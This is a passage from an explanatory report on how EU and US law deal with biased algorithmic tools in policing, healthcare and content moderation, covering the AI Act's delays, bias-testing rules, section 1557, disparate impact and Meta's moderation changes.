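A PredPol-style map would therefore fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties, even though the Oakland simulation produced a two-to-one racial disparity from location data. EU police using one would still have to obey other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out that the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, but the guidelines do not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that nobody had announced any enforcement action. Police could have abandoned the banned tools, few could ever have used them, or nobody may have been checking for violations.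 The European Commission's *AI Act* page still listed the ban in October 2026.

### Delayed duties and sensitive data

The high-risk duties for the uses in the table were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that buys a risk tool in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before the duties apply.

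The same regulation made it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive data, including race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but researchers usually need to know which groups people belong to in order to compare error rates. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Since July 2026, the permission has also covered organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. A hospital can now use sensitive data to test a tool it bought, and a platform can use it to test its hate speech classifier.

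According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which reproduces the new text, an organisation may use sensitive data to test for and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must protect the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such testing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports, and the final text keeps that limit.

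Two of the conditions could hinder good audits. Organisations are not allowed to let other parties access the sensitive data, which seems to rule out simply handing a dataset to an independent researcher. They must also delete the data after a correction, which makes it harder to repeat the test when the developer updates the model or the patients change. The permission does not require anyone except the developers of high-risk systems to test for bias, so a platform can lawfully choose not to measure its error rates by religion.

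### The US rule on hospital tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which are any tools a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a formula on paper to an AI model. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

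The regulation does not forbid race adjustments. A hospital could keep race in a breast cancer model if it had good evidence that removing it would harm Black women. But a tool's inputs are a poor guide to where its bias comes from. A hospital would have had to identify the care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it used age and sex, but none of its inputs would have indicated racial bias. A tool that used only past spending might not appear on the hospital's list. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to discover the problem.

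In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the section 1557 rule's provisions on gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. Hospitals depend on vendors for information about how a tool works. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping a separate requirement that certified health record software give users this information about predictive tools. There seems to be no published study of whether the section 1557 rule has made hospitals change or abandon any tool.

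### Discrimination without intent

Most of the biases in crime maps, care scores and classifiers are unintentional. The legal doctrine that fits them best is *disparate impact*, which makes a neutral practice unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and to begin removing it from their regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department deleted it from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which apply to police forces that receive federal funds.

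An executive order cannot repeal a law passed by Congress or a state, so employees can still sue over disparate impact, which Congress wrote into employment law. Intentional discrimination also remains illegal. The order has more effect on policing. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under the Title VI disparate-impact rules, which left enforcement to the federal agencies. If those agencies stop enforcing the rules, residents who can show that a forecast sends twice as many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, but can't prove intent, lose their main federal remedy.

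### Reasons and appeals on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms choose their classifiers but regulates how they treat users. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must tell the author why, and whether it used automation. Authors can complain free of charge, and so can people who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions are not binding.

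Every year, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks such as the spread of illegal hate speech and harm to freedom of expression or equal treatment, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. They must publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy for each official EU language, which should help expose the weak performance outside English that FRA found. But the Act does not require error rates by religion, ethnicity or dialect, so a platform could publish a good figure for English while wrongly flagging many posts by Muslims.

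Appeals can correct individual errors, but they are a skewed measure of how often errors happen because many people don't complain. They also work only if people can use them. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Digital Services Act, partly because users could not explain their side or supply evidence when they appealed.

Meta, which owns both, had by then reduced its automated enforcement. In January 2025 it announced that its systems would look proactively only for illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, it would usually wait for someone to report a post. It also required more confidence before its systems removed anything, and narrowed its rules on hateful conduct. Meta said that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

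Judging by its own figures, Meta appears to have traded one type of error for another. It reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest quarterly number since 2018.

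The drop in hate speech removals is hard to interpret because Meta changed its definition of hateful conduct at the same time as its enforcement. A post that insults gay people in a newly permitted way no longer counts as hate speech that Meta failed to remove. The published figures also don't show which groups benefited from fewer mistakes or saw more abuse. Relying more on user reports could introduce users' biases, such as the tendency to flag posts describing racism that Lee and colleagues found on a neighbourhood network.

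### Bans, audits and disclosure

A ban makes most sense for predictions about named people, because human reviewers often fail to catch biased advice and someone with no violent record can do little to disprove a forecast of what they might do. Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling in June 2026, arguing that it is discriminatory and can mislead, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). But banning software leaves the old records and habits in place. Police without a forecast still decide whom to watch, and ordinary hot spot maps can be biased too. Nobody seems to have measured whether Santa Cruz's ban changed whom police stop.

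A city could restrict what officials do with a crime forecast instead of banning it. The Markup describes how Newark, New Jersey, used a risk map that linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A local housing organisation used the results to choose lots for affordable homes, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. If such a map is wrong, an unnecessary park harms residents less than an unnecessary police search would.

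Audits can distinguish harmful tools from useful ones, but a ban cannot. The Dutch probation service used a reoffending tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discrimination. The justice ministry then told the service to fix the tool or stop using it, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec in a footnote to a passage on the benefits of crime prediction.

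Impact Pro would have passed an audit that checked only its cost predictions. A law that requires audits should therefore specify an independent measure of the target, such as tests on a random sample of patients or a victim survey. Many police forces would find a survey expensive.

Disclosure costs less and makes independent audits possible. Without it, the journalists could study PredPol only because of a leak, and could test its accuracy only in Plainfield. The objection is that information changes nothing unless somebody has the power and motive to act on it. Plainfield, for example, had already stopped using the software when The Markup published its success rate. Disclosure can also omit essential information. The EU's public database of moderation decisions includes platforms' reasons but not the posts, so researchers can't use it to check whether a removal was right.

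Transplants among Black candidates rose after the US kidney transplant policy, which is the clearest evidence that a rule changed outcomes. The policy specified a formula, a correction and a date, so hospitals could check their compliance patient by patient. A duty to make "reasonable efforts" covers far more tools, but a regulator will find it much harder to show that a hospital has broken it.
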